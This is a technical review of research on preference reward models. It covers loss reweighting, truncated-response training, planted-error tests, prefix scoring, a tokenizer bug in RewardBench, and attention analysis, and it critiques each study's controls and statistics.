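Here μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats the weight as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower its loss by moving vectors apart to shrink the weight. If μ is 1, the refusal pair gets a weight of about 0.5 and the code pair about 5. Both output-layer gradients then have length 0.73.

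The experiments trained gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, one sampled from Unified-Feedback and one from the Skywork series. All runs lasted one epoch and used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. On Unified-Feedback, the comparison included three other changes to the loss. Two use a margin m, the difference between the dataset's ratings of the two responses. The first subtracts m inside the sigmoid, as −log σ(d − m), so pairs with clearly different ratings need a larger d to reach the same loss. The second multiplies the loss by m, as −m log σ(d), which gives those pairs more weight. The third change, label smoothing, sets the target preference probability to 0.9 rather than 1, in case some labels are wrong.

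| Loss (trained on Unified-Feedback) | Reasoning accuracy, gemma-2b-it | Reasoning accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75.4% | 71.7% |
| Margin inside | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| Margin outside | 78.1% | 72.8% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| NormBT | 80.7% | 76.9% |

On the Skywork data, NormBT raised Reasoning accuracy from 77.5% to 80.7% for gemma-2b-it and from 67.1% to 74.6% for the Llama model. The gain averaged 5.3 percentage points over all four combinations. Changes in the other categories were smaller and sometimes negative. Reasoning results vary considerably between runs, but with five random seeds and half the data, the gain was still 5.2 points, with a reported uncertainty of 2.1. The responses NormBT selected in best-of-n sampling were also better, as scored by a larger reward model trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset.

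### Does better accuracy confirm the explanation?

Some results match the explanation's predictions. Among RewardBench pairs on which the Bradley-Terry and NormBT models disagreed, NormBT had its largest advantage at small distances. Weights based on cosine similarity left gemma-2b-it's Reasoning accuracy at 75.4%, and weights based on the average of all token vectors lowered it to 71.0%. The only version that helped used the distance between the readout tokens' vectors, which is the distance that appears in the gradient formula.

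Other results suggest that part of the gain comes from NormBT changing the overall size of the updates, as well as the balance between pairs. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each whole update without changing the relative weights of pairs within a batch, raised Reasoning accuracy to 78.0%, a gain nearly half as large as NormBT's. Removing the running average μ from NormBT also leaves those relative weights unchanged, but Reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0%, ten points below the ordinary loss. The overall size of the updates evidently matters a great deal, but Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the ordinary loss extensively, so a poorly chosen step size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

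NormBT was also tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle differences. It raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 29.5% to 32.5%, but accuracy on code stayed at chance (50.2% with the ordinary loss and 50.1% with NormBT). Code with a small bug is the clearest case of a small but decisive difference, so if the explanation is right, NormBT should have helped there. Perhaps a model with two billion parameters doesn't detect these bugs at all, in which case giving the pair more weight would not help.

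NormBT also can't correct the bias in the politeness example. Every pair there has the same distance, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, so every pair gets the same weight and the model still learns politeness first. NormBT changes the balance between pairs but not between the features within a pair, so it helps with a subtle feature only if the data include pairs in which little else differs. Annotators may label such pairs least reliably, and Xie and colleagues warn that NormBT could amplify the noise from near-duplicates.

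The measurements support the gradient formula well. They give weaker support to the claim that reward models miss subtle errors because the gradients are small, since none of these training runs varied the distance while holding the error and update size fixed.

### Large differences need not be early

Neither the pairwise loss nor the gradient formula has a term for position. A difference in the opening affects training more than one in the ending only if it changes the readout token's vector more or favors the chosen response in more pairs. A refusal usually differs from a compliant answer from its first words to its last, so the difference is both large and early, while the extra plus sign in the grading function is a small difference that comes late.

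If chosen responses in a dataset usually ended with a clear summary and rejected ones broke off mid-sentence, the same training could lead the reward model to learn the difference between endings first. Gradient descent favors large and frequent differences, and whether these occur early in the responses depends on the dataset.

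## Training on shortened responses

A researcher can find out where in the responses a dataset's signal lies by cutting off the end of every response, training a reward model on what remains and measuring how much its accuracy drops. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that removing half of each response reduced accuracy very little. They conclude that most of what distinguishes chosen from rejected responses is in the early tokens. Their example is a pair of answers to whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Each answer names a number in its first sentence and the rest justifies that choice, so the first sentence is enough to identify the correct answer.

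### Half the tokens, similar accuracy

Qi and colleagues trained gemma-2b-it with the Bradley-Terry loss on three public datasets: Skywork-Reward-Preference, UltraFeedback and a collection from the RLHFlow project. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the full responses and four on shortened copies, which kept only the first 50, 40, 33 or 25% of the tokens in each response. The preference labels stayed the same. Every model then ranked the two responses in each RewardBench pair.

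| Training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The last row comes from a follow-up experiment. Language models wrote the responses in the first three datasets one token after another, and Qi and colleagues suspected that this might shift the signal towards the beginning of the response. So they repeated the test on SHP, where people both wrote the responses and chose between them. The pattern held, and training on just a quarter of each response lowered the score by only three points. However, the Reasoning score had little room to fall, because the SHP model trained on full responses reached only 56% there.

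Another experiment used UltraFeedback alone, with a separate reward model for each of four criteria and cuts down to 10%.

| Criterion | Full | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89% | 90% | 90% | 87% | 82% | 73% |
| Honesty | 87% | 88% | 87% | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Instruction following | 91% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Truthfulness | 85% | 84% | 84% | 83% | 81% | 64% |

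Qi and colleagues write in the text that they shortened the training responses for this experiment, but in the table's caption they write that they shortened the test responses instead. Both descriptions remain in the version they presented at a workshop in July 2025. The text is more likely to be right because it matches the procedure of the RewardBench experiment, but nothing else in the paper settles the question.

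On either reading, the first half of a response contains plenty of usable signal. The 10% column is harder to interpret. If Qi and colleagues cut only the training responses, the models scored whole responses during the test and could apply what they had learned from openings, such as a preference for a certain tone, to the rest of the text. If they cut only the test responses, the models had to score prefixes after training on complete responses. That training doesn't determine how a model scores prefixes, so the openings could contain more signal than the figures suggest.

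### The missing control

A reward model trained on first halves gets no information from the second halves, so its accuracy doesn't show how second halves affect the scores of a model trained on whole responses. Measuring that effect requires testing how much the trained whole-response model's scores change when the second halves change.

The experiment also doesn't show that most of the signal comes early in the responses. In three hypothetical datasets, the first halves of the responses point to the chosen one in 85% of pairs. The datasets differ only in the second halves. The table gives the accuracy of an ideal reward model trained and tested on each part.

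| Second half | First half only | Second half only | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no signal | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Repeats the first half's signal | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Has its own signal, also right in 85% of pairs | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The bottom right figure is still 85%, although the whole response contains twice as much evidence. If errors from the two halves are independent, both halves are right in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of pairs, and they disagree in 25.5%. When they disagree, the model can only guess, which adds 12.75% and brings the total to 85%. The second half still helps, because the model can be 97% confident when the halves agree, and its average loss falls from 0.42 to 0.28. Real evidence varies in strength, so a second source would usually raise accuracy somewhat, but accuracy can understate what the later text contributes.

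In all three datasets, removing the second half of each response does not make the reward model worse. Distinguishing the first dataset from the other two would require a model trained on second halves, and Qi and colleagues report no such control in either version of their paper. Without it, their results are compatible with the claim that any half of a response is enough. This is plausible for features such as tone, vocabulary and formatting, which tend to be consistent throughout a response.

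The second half of a response is an imperfect control because it often begins mid-sentence and refers to earlier text that has been removed. A model trained on it might therefore do badly even if it contained as much signal as the first half. A middle section of the same length would have a similar problem, so comparing it with the second half would help separate the effect of position from the effect of missing context.

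An experiment on a different question shows how much a matched control can change the interpretation of a result. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether very common tokens, such as "the" and commas, carry any preference signal. They deleted these tokens from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and ran PairRM, an already trained model that compares two responses. Its agreement with the human labels fell from 67.8% to 61.4%, but deleting the same number of random tokens lowered agreement further, to 56.7%. Keeping only the common tokens gave 51.7%, close to chance. Damage to the text therefore probably explains much of the first drop. They varied the type of token rather than its position, so their result doesn't supply the missing control for first halves.

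### Large swings between categories

The similar totals also hide large changes in RewardBench's four categories.

| Category | Skywork, full | Skywork, 50% | RLHFlow, full | RLHFlow, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7% | 73.2% | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.4% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 45.6% |
| Safety | 82.2% | 80.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Reasoning | 70.4% | 77.7% | 59.8% | 83.7% |

On Skywork, Reasoning rises by 7.3 points, which almost cancels a 7.5-point fall in Chat. On RLHFlow, the improvement comes entirely from Reasoning, which rises by 24 points and then falls to 57% when the models train on a quarter of each response. Qi and colleagues suggest that shortening responses removes noise from the data. That might explain why training on half of each response works better than training on all of it, but it isn't obvious why the noise would affect Reasoning so much more than the other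 categories.

Differences between training runs might explain a swing of 24 points, but the choice of test pairs can't, because Reasoning contains 1,431 pairs and the sampling error is little more than one point. Qi and colleagues report one result per setting and no repeated runs, so it is impossible to tell how much of each change comes from the shortening. Xie and colleagues, who also trained gemma-2b-it on 80,000 Skywork pairs, got 77.5% on Reasoning with full responses and the ordinary loss. Their score is seven points higher than that of Qi and colleagues' full-response model and about equal to that of the half-response model, so the choice of training settings may matter as much as shortening the responses.

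The way the Reasoning score is calculated could magnify such differences. The 447 mathematics pairs count for half of the score, although they make up less than a third of the pairs. In these pairs, people wrote the correct solutions but not the incorrect ones. If one training run produced a model that always favored the human style and another produced a model that always disfavored it, their Reasoning scores could differ by up to 50 points even if they detected errors equally well.

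The reported totals don't equal the average of the four categories, with or without weighting by the number of pairs, and Qi and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them. A plain average for Skywork gives 75.9% for full responses, 75.7% at half and 75.2% at 40%, so the apparent advantage of the 40% cut disappears. For UltraFeedback, the plain average rises from 71.1% to 72.6% at half, whereas the reported total falls. By either measure, training on half of each response lowers average accuracy little, if at all. Finer comparisons, such as whether training on 40% beats training on the full response, are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

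### Cutting by proportion preserves relative length

Cutting both responses in a pair to the same fraction of their length removes their endings but preserves their relative length, which is a common cue in preference data. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, halving them leaves 150 and 100, so the chosen response is still one and a half times as long. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model can learn this from the shortened data almost as easily as from the originals.

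The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the first half's content from the effect of its length, which indicates how long the whole response was. Cutting both responses after the same number of tokens would remove this length information, at least for pairs in which neither response ends before the cut.

### Early tokens in models that generate text

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO on the Skywork data. GPT-4o then compared its answers with those of a baseline model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The model's length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% before fine-tuning, 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% after training on half of each response and 21.1% after training on a quarter. Training on full responses raised the win rate by only about 3.5 points, so any contribution from the second half would be hard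 to detect in this test.

Qi and colleagues also measured where in a response DPO changes a model. At each position, they calculated the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of a DPO model and those of its reference model, the version from before DPO. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. It was large for the first tokens and then fell steeply. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*.

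This is good evidence about how DPO changes language models, but weak evidence about where the preference signal lies, because a generated opening influences everything after it. In the example about 14 pens, suppose annotators care only about the final price. The reference model begins half its answers with "14 times 3 is" and the other half with "Pens are cheap, so about". After DPO, the model begins 90% of its answers with the calculation. Once either model has written "14 times 3 is", it continues with "42" almost every time. The divergence is therefore 0.37 at the first word and close to zero at the price, even though annotators chose between answers only by price.

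Shao and colleagues found that the model's probability for the next token rises along the response, to as much as 0.9, as the earlier text narrows the options. But a scalar reward model scores a finished response, so changing the last number can affect the score as much as changing the first word.

Qi and colleagues also used the DPO model to generate only the first tokens of a response and the reference model to generate the rest. For the same total divergence from the reference model, these responses received higher rewards than responses generated by blending the two models at every token. This fits the idea that a good opening leads to a good continuation. In a limitation added to the workshop paper, they acknowledge that DPO itself may be poor at learning preferences beyond the first tokens, which would also explain why shortened data worked so well.

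### Equal lengths, random tokens and early tokens

The closest later experiments also train language models directly rather than scalar reward models. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of using only part of each response in DPO and SimPO. SimPO is similar to DPO but averages the log-probability over a response's tokens and needs no reference model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

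| Tokens used in training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| First half of each response | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Both responses cut to the length of the shorter one | 24.7% | 24.2% |
| A random subset of tokens (SamPO) | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| All tokens, with rapidly falling weights (D²PO) | 15.1% | 12.5% |

Keeping the first half of each response helped DPO and hurt SimPO, so this part of Qi and colleagues' finding replicates only for DPO. Cutting both responses to equal length helped both methods, and it helped DPO more than keeping the first half did. Training DPO on a random subset of tokens achieved most of the same gain, even though the subset doesn't favor early tokens. DPO adds up a term for every token, so it tends to favor longer responses, and both of these ways of shortening reduce that tendency. DPO's gains from shortened data may therefore depend more on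 response length than on token position.

The SimPO results give more support to the early-token explanation, since the random subset didn't help and the equal-length cut did. But D²PO, which Shao and colleagues proposed, emphasizes early tokens even more and did much worse. With a typical setting, it gives a token after position 200 less than 2% of the first token's weight. Shao and colleagues report that D²PO beats DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on the same benchmark in their own experiments, so its value seems to depend on the model and training setup.

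Different parts of a response may also contain overlapping signal. In *ConfPO* (2025), rewards computed from different selections of tokens all eventually ranked the preference pairs accurately. But training only on tokens that the language model already predicted with high confidence did not improve its responses. Tokens that are enough to tell the chosen response from the rejected one can evidently still be of little use for improving a model's writing.

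Xiao and colleagues also measured directly how early the difference in quality appears. They cut both responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at the same position, had language models complete each prefix several times, and scored the results with the reward model ArmoRM. Completions of the chosen response's prefix scored higher from very early on, and the gap grew with longer prefixes, but more and more slowly. This is better evidence for an early signal than the training results, because equal cuts remove most of the information about length and the effect of each additional stretch of text is measured. The scores still include the opening's influence on what follows, since a model given a careful opening will usually continue carefully.

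How early a better response differs from a worse one depends on the task. On a safety dataset, cutting the training responses to equal length raised the share of safe answers from the DPO-trained Mistral model from 45.2% to 82.1%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to refusals, which usually differ from compliant answers in the first few words. They also checked how often the ranking of two responses stayed the same after the cut. On a dataset where it stayed the same for 93.8% of pairs, the equal-length cut lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points. On two datasets where it stayed the same for more than 98%, the cut raised the win rate by 2.0 and 2.9 points. They warn that the method may not work for mathematics, where the final answer can decide which response is better.

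## Planted errors, deleted steps and partial responses

Other experiments leave the training data unchanged and edit the text given to a trained reward model. The edit can add an error, delete a step or remove the ending. These experiments measure how much the score changes with each edit, not where in the response the training signal is located.

### Errors planted in long responses

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested how an error's position affects a reward model's chance of detecting it. They took 100 instructions from their benchmark of long responses and had Gemini 2.5 answer each one at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. To make the rejected response, they inserted either a false statement, which GPT-4o wrote to fit the surrounding text, or a harmful phrase from a fixed list. To make the chosen response, they inserted a similar but true or harmless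 passage at the same position.

For example, two versions of an article about the Moon might each contain an extra sentence about the first landing, one giving the date as 1969 and the other as 1972. Because the insertion interrupts both texts, a reward model can't rank the pair correctly just by penalizing the interruption. Huang and colleagues left out reasoning tasks, where an inserted error would also disrupt the logic of the steps around it.

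The number of insertions grows with length, at one per 1,000 tokens. Each insertion seems to have produced a separate pair, since the eight lengths allow 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 insertions, and multiplying these by 100 instructions and two types of error gives 7,200 pairs, exactly the reported total. If so, an 8,000-token response contains one error rather than eight. Each combination of length, position and error type would then have 100 pairs, which gives a standard error of about four points at 80% accuracy. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single combination.

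Huang and colleagues ran the test on one scalar model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and one generative model, GPT-4o. The Skywork model was most accurate when the error came near the end, and its accuracy depended less on length than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o did well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It detected errors at the beginning or end more often than errors in the middle. Researchers had already observed this "lost in the middle" pattern when language models retrieve information from long documents.

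The Skywork result is direct evidence of sensitivity to position, because the two responses in each pair differ only in the inserted passage. It is compatible with Qi and colleagues' results on shortened Skywork data, which concern where in a response the signal is located.

A false date that lowers the score by 0.01 counts as much toward accuracy as one that lowers it by 2. The test therefore measures how reliably an error at each position lowers the score, but not the size of the drop.

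### Why early errors might be harder to detect

Huang and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from training. The two sequences in a training pair share a prompt and differ only after it, so the reward model may learn to give more weight to the later part of its input. This would explain why a model gives little weight to the prompt, but every planted error is in the response. If the prompt had 100 tokens and the response 4,000, the training pairs would differ from the start of the response, at token 101. The model might have learned a cruder rule, such as giving little weight to the first few hundred tokens of any input, but that would affect only a small part of a long response.

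Another possible explanation is that late errors are closer to the readout token. Information about a late error can reach that token directly, while information about an early error may have to compete with thousands of later tokens. Zang similarly argues that causal attention makes reward models focus on late text, an explanation that doesn't require the training pairs to differ mainly at the end.

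This explanation has a problem too. An error at the start of an 8,000-token response is four times as far from the readout token as one at the start of a 2,000-token response. If accuracy fell with distance, average accuracy over all positions should be clearly lower for longer responses. The Skywork model's robustness to length counts against the explanation, although Huang and colleagues describe the model as robust only in comparison with GPT-4o.

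A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding neutral text before the error in both responses. The error would then come proportionally later in the response but stay the same distance from the readout token. Huang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The test also used only one model of each type, so it can't show that the difference comes from how the models give their judgments. The Skywork model and GPT-4o also have different developers and training data. GPT-4o may not represent generative models well, since its overall score of 60.9% was the lowest of the 22 models in the benchmark's main results. The Skywork model scored 68.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 74.6%.

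### Reasoning and training length

The full benchmark compares more models. For reasoning, a model has to rank a correct solution above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. In the other four categories, it has to rank the chosen response above three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. In one setting, the generative models read all the responses together. In another, they scored each response separately, as the scalar models did.

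| Model | Type | Reasoning, responses read together | Reasoning, responses scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 90.2% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 78.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 73.1% | 64.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar | – | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | – | 68.6% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that generative models judge reasoning better because they can write out a chain of thought, while scalar models can't get far beyond 70%. The results are less clear-cut, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model above 90% and a scalar model with just three billion parameters did slightly better than GPT-4.1.

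When the three generative models in the table scored responses separately, they did worse than every scalar model in the main results. Some of this drop occurs because generative models often give two responses the same score, and the benchmark counts ties as errors. The generative models' advantage may therefore come partly from comparing solutions directly, as well as from the written reasoning.

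Huang and colleagues also built 30,000 training pairs, divided them into four groups by response length, and trained scalar and generative models on each group. The scalar models' accuracy hardly changed between groups, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer responses. This suggests that the Skywork model isn't the only one robust to length. The experiment doesn't show whether an error's position matters, because the trained models ranked ordinary long responses without planted errors.

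### Deleting the question or half of the solution

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) made larger edits to mathematics problems and their solutions. In one example, the question is how many positive divisors 196 has. The solution is to factor 196 into 2² × 7², add one to each exponent and multiply the results to get 9. In some tests they deleted the question, replaced it with an unrelated one, or changed its number from 196 to 200. In others they deleted the first half of the solution's steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

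Xu and colleagues tested four reward models, none of which is pairwise by their account. They focus on models that developers train on right-or-wrong labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Two of the four are process reward models from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two, from the RLHFlow project, are a process reward model and an outcome reward model, which judges the solution as a whole. The scores run from 0 to 1, and a process model's score for a solution is the score it gives the last step.

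Xu and colleagues measured sensitivity as the absolute difference between the scores before and after each edit. They used 32 solutions per question and plotted the distribution of these differences for the smaller Skywork model, without reporting averages. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Deleting the second half of the steps often changed them more than deleting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Changing the question's numbers had the largest effect of the three edits to the question.

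Another experiment used the scores of the edited texts for best-of-n sampling. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected solutions on four mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the solutions scored by the Skywork models, and a much weaker one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote those scored by the RLHFlow models.

| Text given to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | RLHFlow outcome model, best of 8 | RLHFlow process model, best of 8 |
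|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Original question and solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question deleted | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of steps deleted | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of steps deleted | 64.6% | 64.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Question replaced with another | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The Skywork columns can show only small differences, because even the original texts improved accuracy by just two or three points. Some of the variation is also noise. With eight candidates per problem, the smaller Skywork model selected a correct solution for 84.6% of MATH500 problems when it scored the original texts, but for 87.0% after Xu and colleagues deleted the second half of each solution.

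Deleting the question removed almost a third of the RLHFlow outcome model's 10.4-point gain, so the question does matter. Replacing it with an unrelated question made selection with either RLHFlow model slightly worse than no selection.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it correctly answers the question. But a solution often restates enough of the problem for a reader to reconstruct it. The solution about 196 does this in its first sentence, so a model can judge it fairly well without the question. The experiment with changed numbers doesn't reveal a flaw either. If the question asks about 200, which has 12 divisors, the answer 9 is wrong and the score should fall. The failures with unrelated questions suggest that these models compare the solution with the question when given both.

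The evidence on position is mixed. Deleting the second half of each solution removed nearly all of the larger Skywork model's three-point gain, while deleting the first half removed about one point. For the outcome model, the choice of half made almost no difference. The second half usually contains the final answer, which determines whether the solution is correct, so the Skywork result could be due to that content rather than a general preference for late text. Planted errors avoid this problem because the same kind of error can appear anywhere in a solution.

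### How well prefix scores predict final scores

A solution without its second half is a prefix. Process reward models learn to score prefixes, but the pairwise loss doesn't determine how a scalar reward model scores them, so only measurements can show whether those scores are useful.

Several methods from 2024, including ARGS, used such scores to guide a language model while it wrote. When Rashid and colleagues tested ARGS on English-to-German translation, it scored 29.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 31.7 without guidance. Guidance from a reward model trained on prefixes raised the score to 33.2. The reported uncertainties are around 3.5 points, though, so the ranking could be due to chance. Cascade Reward Sampling scored whole segments instead of single tokens, ending each segment where the language model was uncertain about what came next.

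*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) used prefix scores to reduce the compute that best-of-n sampling needs. Its program starts a very large number of responses at once. Whenever the graphics processor is about to run out of memory, the reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the program drops a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores.

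In one paper's main example, the prompt asks how to hack into a bank account, and one response refuses while another begins to explain. After 256 tokens, the refusal scored 2.92 and the explanation −1.88. Their final scores were 8.19 and −0.50. Among 1,000 responses, stopping every one that scored below 2.92 at that point would have kept the best response and saved about 85% of the tokens.

This example is favorable because refusals stand out early. Nobody knows the right threshold in advance, either. But the method also worked in practice. Sun and colleagues used one graphics processor to reach scores that required 16 to 32 with ordinary best-of-n sampling. Prefix scores don't have to be very accurate for this, because with thousands of candidates, the program can discard many good responses by mistake and still finish with an excellent one.

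Later studies report high correlations between partial and final scores. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), the reward model ArmoRM's scores for the first 100 tokens of a response had a correlation of 0.81 with its final scores. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which raises the correlation because their partial and final scores were identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* also reports Kendall's rank correlation, which rose from 0.42 after the first block of text to 0.84 after the third. Without ties, this means that partial and final scores put two randomly chosen texts in the same order 71% of the time after the first block and 92% after the third. As with the study's other correlations, part of this agreement could come from a constant shared by all scores for the same prompt.

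Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes that constant and gives much weaker results. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored prefixes of responses from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The chosen response's prefix scored higher in 57% of pairs after five tokens and in 60% after 50. They compare these figures with an ideal of 100%, but accuracy on this dataset is usually 60 to 70% even for complete responses.

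GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also judged which prefix was better, as a substitute for human judges. The reward models agreed with these judgments more than 65% of the time at every prefix length. However, the judgments matched the original human choice between the complete responses less than 45% of the time after five tokens. A reward model can therefore give plausible scores to prefixes and still predict the final choice poorly.

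### Reading the score at a middle token

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary scalar models on Skywork preference data and applied the linear layer to the middle token of each response as well as the last. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 92.6% of the test pairs correctly at the last token but only 51.1% at the middle one. Models based on Qwen3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, ranked 48% to 60% of pairs correctly at the middle token.

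These results seem to contradict the high correlations in other studies, possibly because the methods score partial responses differently. With causal attention, a reward model's output at the middle token is the same as its output for the first half alone, without an end-of-sequence token. A program that scores a shortened text as if it were complete may add that token. The reward model then receives a response that ends abruptly but includes the token it learned to score from. Some reward models don't score from the last token. DeBERTa, the model in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, reads text in both directions and computes its score from a token at the beginning.

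Nikulkov then added two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. The first penalizes the squared difference between the output at each token and the final score, and the second penalizes jumps in the output between neighboring tokens. Suppose 75% of responses with a certain opening get a final score of 3 and the rest get −1. The first penalty is then smallest when the output after the opening is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2, the average final score.

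With these penalties, accuracy rose sharply at the middle token but hardly changed at the last token. The table shows results for models trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss, last token | Ordinary loss, middle token | With penalties, last token | With penalties, middle token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 92.6% | 53.4% | 92.1% | 84.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 81.1% | 52.6% | 81.9% | 76.1% |
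| Anthropic (helpful and harmless) | 72.2% | 53.3% | 72.5% | 66.1% |

By the middle token, the models with penalties achieved about 82% of their above-chance accuracy on Skywork and UltraFeedback, and about 72% on Anthropic's data. The first half therefore does contain signal, despite the ordinary models' near-chance results.

This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding and has the same weaknesses. The position of the middle token still reveals which response is longer, and there is no comparison with second halves.

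In one demonstration, the penalties also showed where an error affected the score. A response to a prompt for the first ten Fibonacci numbers contained a 10 where the 8 should be. The output of the model with penalties dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the correct numbers after it. The ordinary model's output fluctuated too much to show where the error was.

### When the end-of-sequence token is missing

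Even with the penalties, the score often jumped at the end-of-sequence token. Nikulkov considers this reasonable because a response can still add correct or incorrect information until that token ends it. The token matters even more for an ordinary scalar model, since computing the score at another token could make an accurate reward model rank pairs almost at random.

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes one way this can happen, which RewardBench's developers found while investigating a user's complaint. The user had run the same reward model on the same data three times, changing only the number of texts processed at once. The model's preferences matched the labels 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% of the time.

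The developers inspected the output of several tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The tokenizer for one Mistral-based reward model cut the last tokens from texts that were too long and failed to add an end-of-sequence token, although it was configured to add one. The standard Hugging Face software uses that token to find where to compute the score, and can compute it at the wrong place if the token is missing.

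The developers turned off the shortening and moved the padding (filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long) from the end of each text to the beginning. For the model in the complaint, agreement ranged from 43.1% to 47.7% before the changes and from 46.5% to 47.9% afterwards.

How much the missing token contributed is unclear. The developers made both changes at once, found the missing token in a different model from the one in the complaint, and say it may be unrelated. They found other faults too. In a test of DeBERTa, five identical copies of a text received scores from −1.98 to −2.74 because the software handled batches incorrectly. Interconnects concludes that most accuracy results have an unavoidable error of one to three percentage points. Some of the differences in best-of-n accuracy that Xu and colleagues report are no larger than that.

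Cutting off the end of long texts would be especially harmful in a test with planted errors, because it could remove the error as well as the end-of-sequence token. The model would then receive two identical responses and could not rank them correctly. Truncation is unlikely to explain the Skywork model's results, because it would make late errors the hardest to detect, and the model detected those most easily.

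## Attention maps, masking and probes of internal representations

Editing a response and scoring it again shows whether a reward model is sensitive to the edit, but not how the model computes the score. Some researchers therefore examine the model itself by reading its attention weights, hiding parts of its input, or training small classifiers to recover properties of a response from the model's internal vectors.

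### What an attention map shows

An attention map is a table of attention weights, with one row for each token. A layer computes several of these tables in parallel, so researchers usually average them, often across several layers.

A token's contribution to the score depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Each layer of the transformer computes a value vector v for every token, and the readout token receives the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight a. If nothing else happened before the linear layer, whose weight vector is w, each token would add a × (v · w) to the score. A token with an attention weight of 0.6 would add only 0.006 if v · w were 0.01, while a token with an attention weight of 0.05 would add 0.2 if v · w were 4.

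Large attention weights on uninformative tokens are common. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes attention sinks, where the first few tokens of a sequence get disproportionately high weights.

Attention maps also omit residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing vector. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compares the estimated and measured influence of each input token on a transformer. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch was about 85% smaller for an estimate that included residual connections than for one based on attention weights alone.

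### Attention to the dialogue history

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Each pair in the dataset is two possible replies in a conversation, so the context (their term for the prompt) includes any earlier turns as well as the user's latest message. The model's input is a start marker, the context, an end-of-sequence marker, the response and a second end-of-sequence marker, which is the readout token.

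The table shows average attention shares on the validation set, with the five segments of the context added together.

| Layers | Start marker and middle marker | Context | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 66% | 22% | 13% |
| 5–8 | 89% | 5% | 6% |
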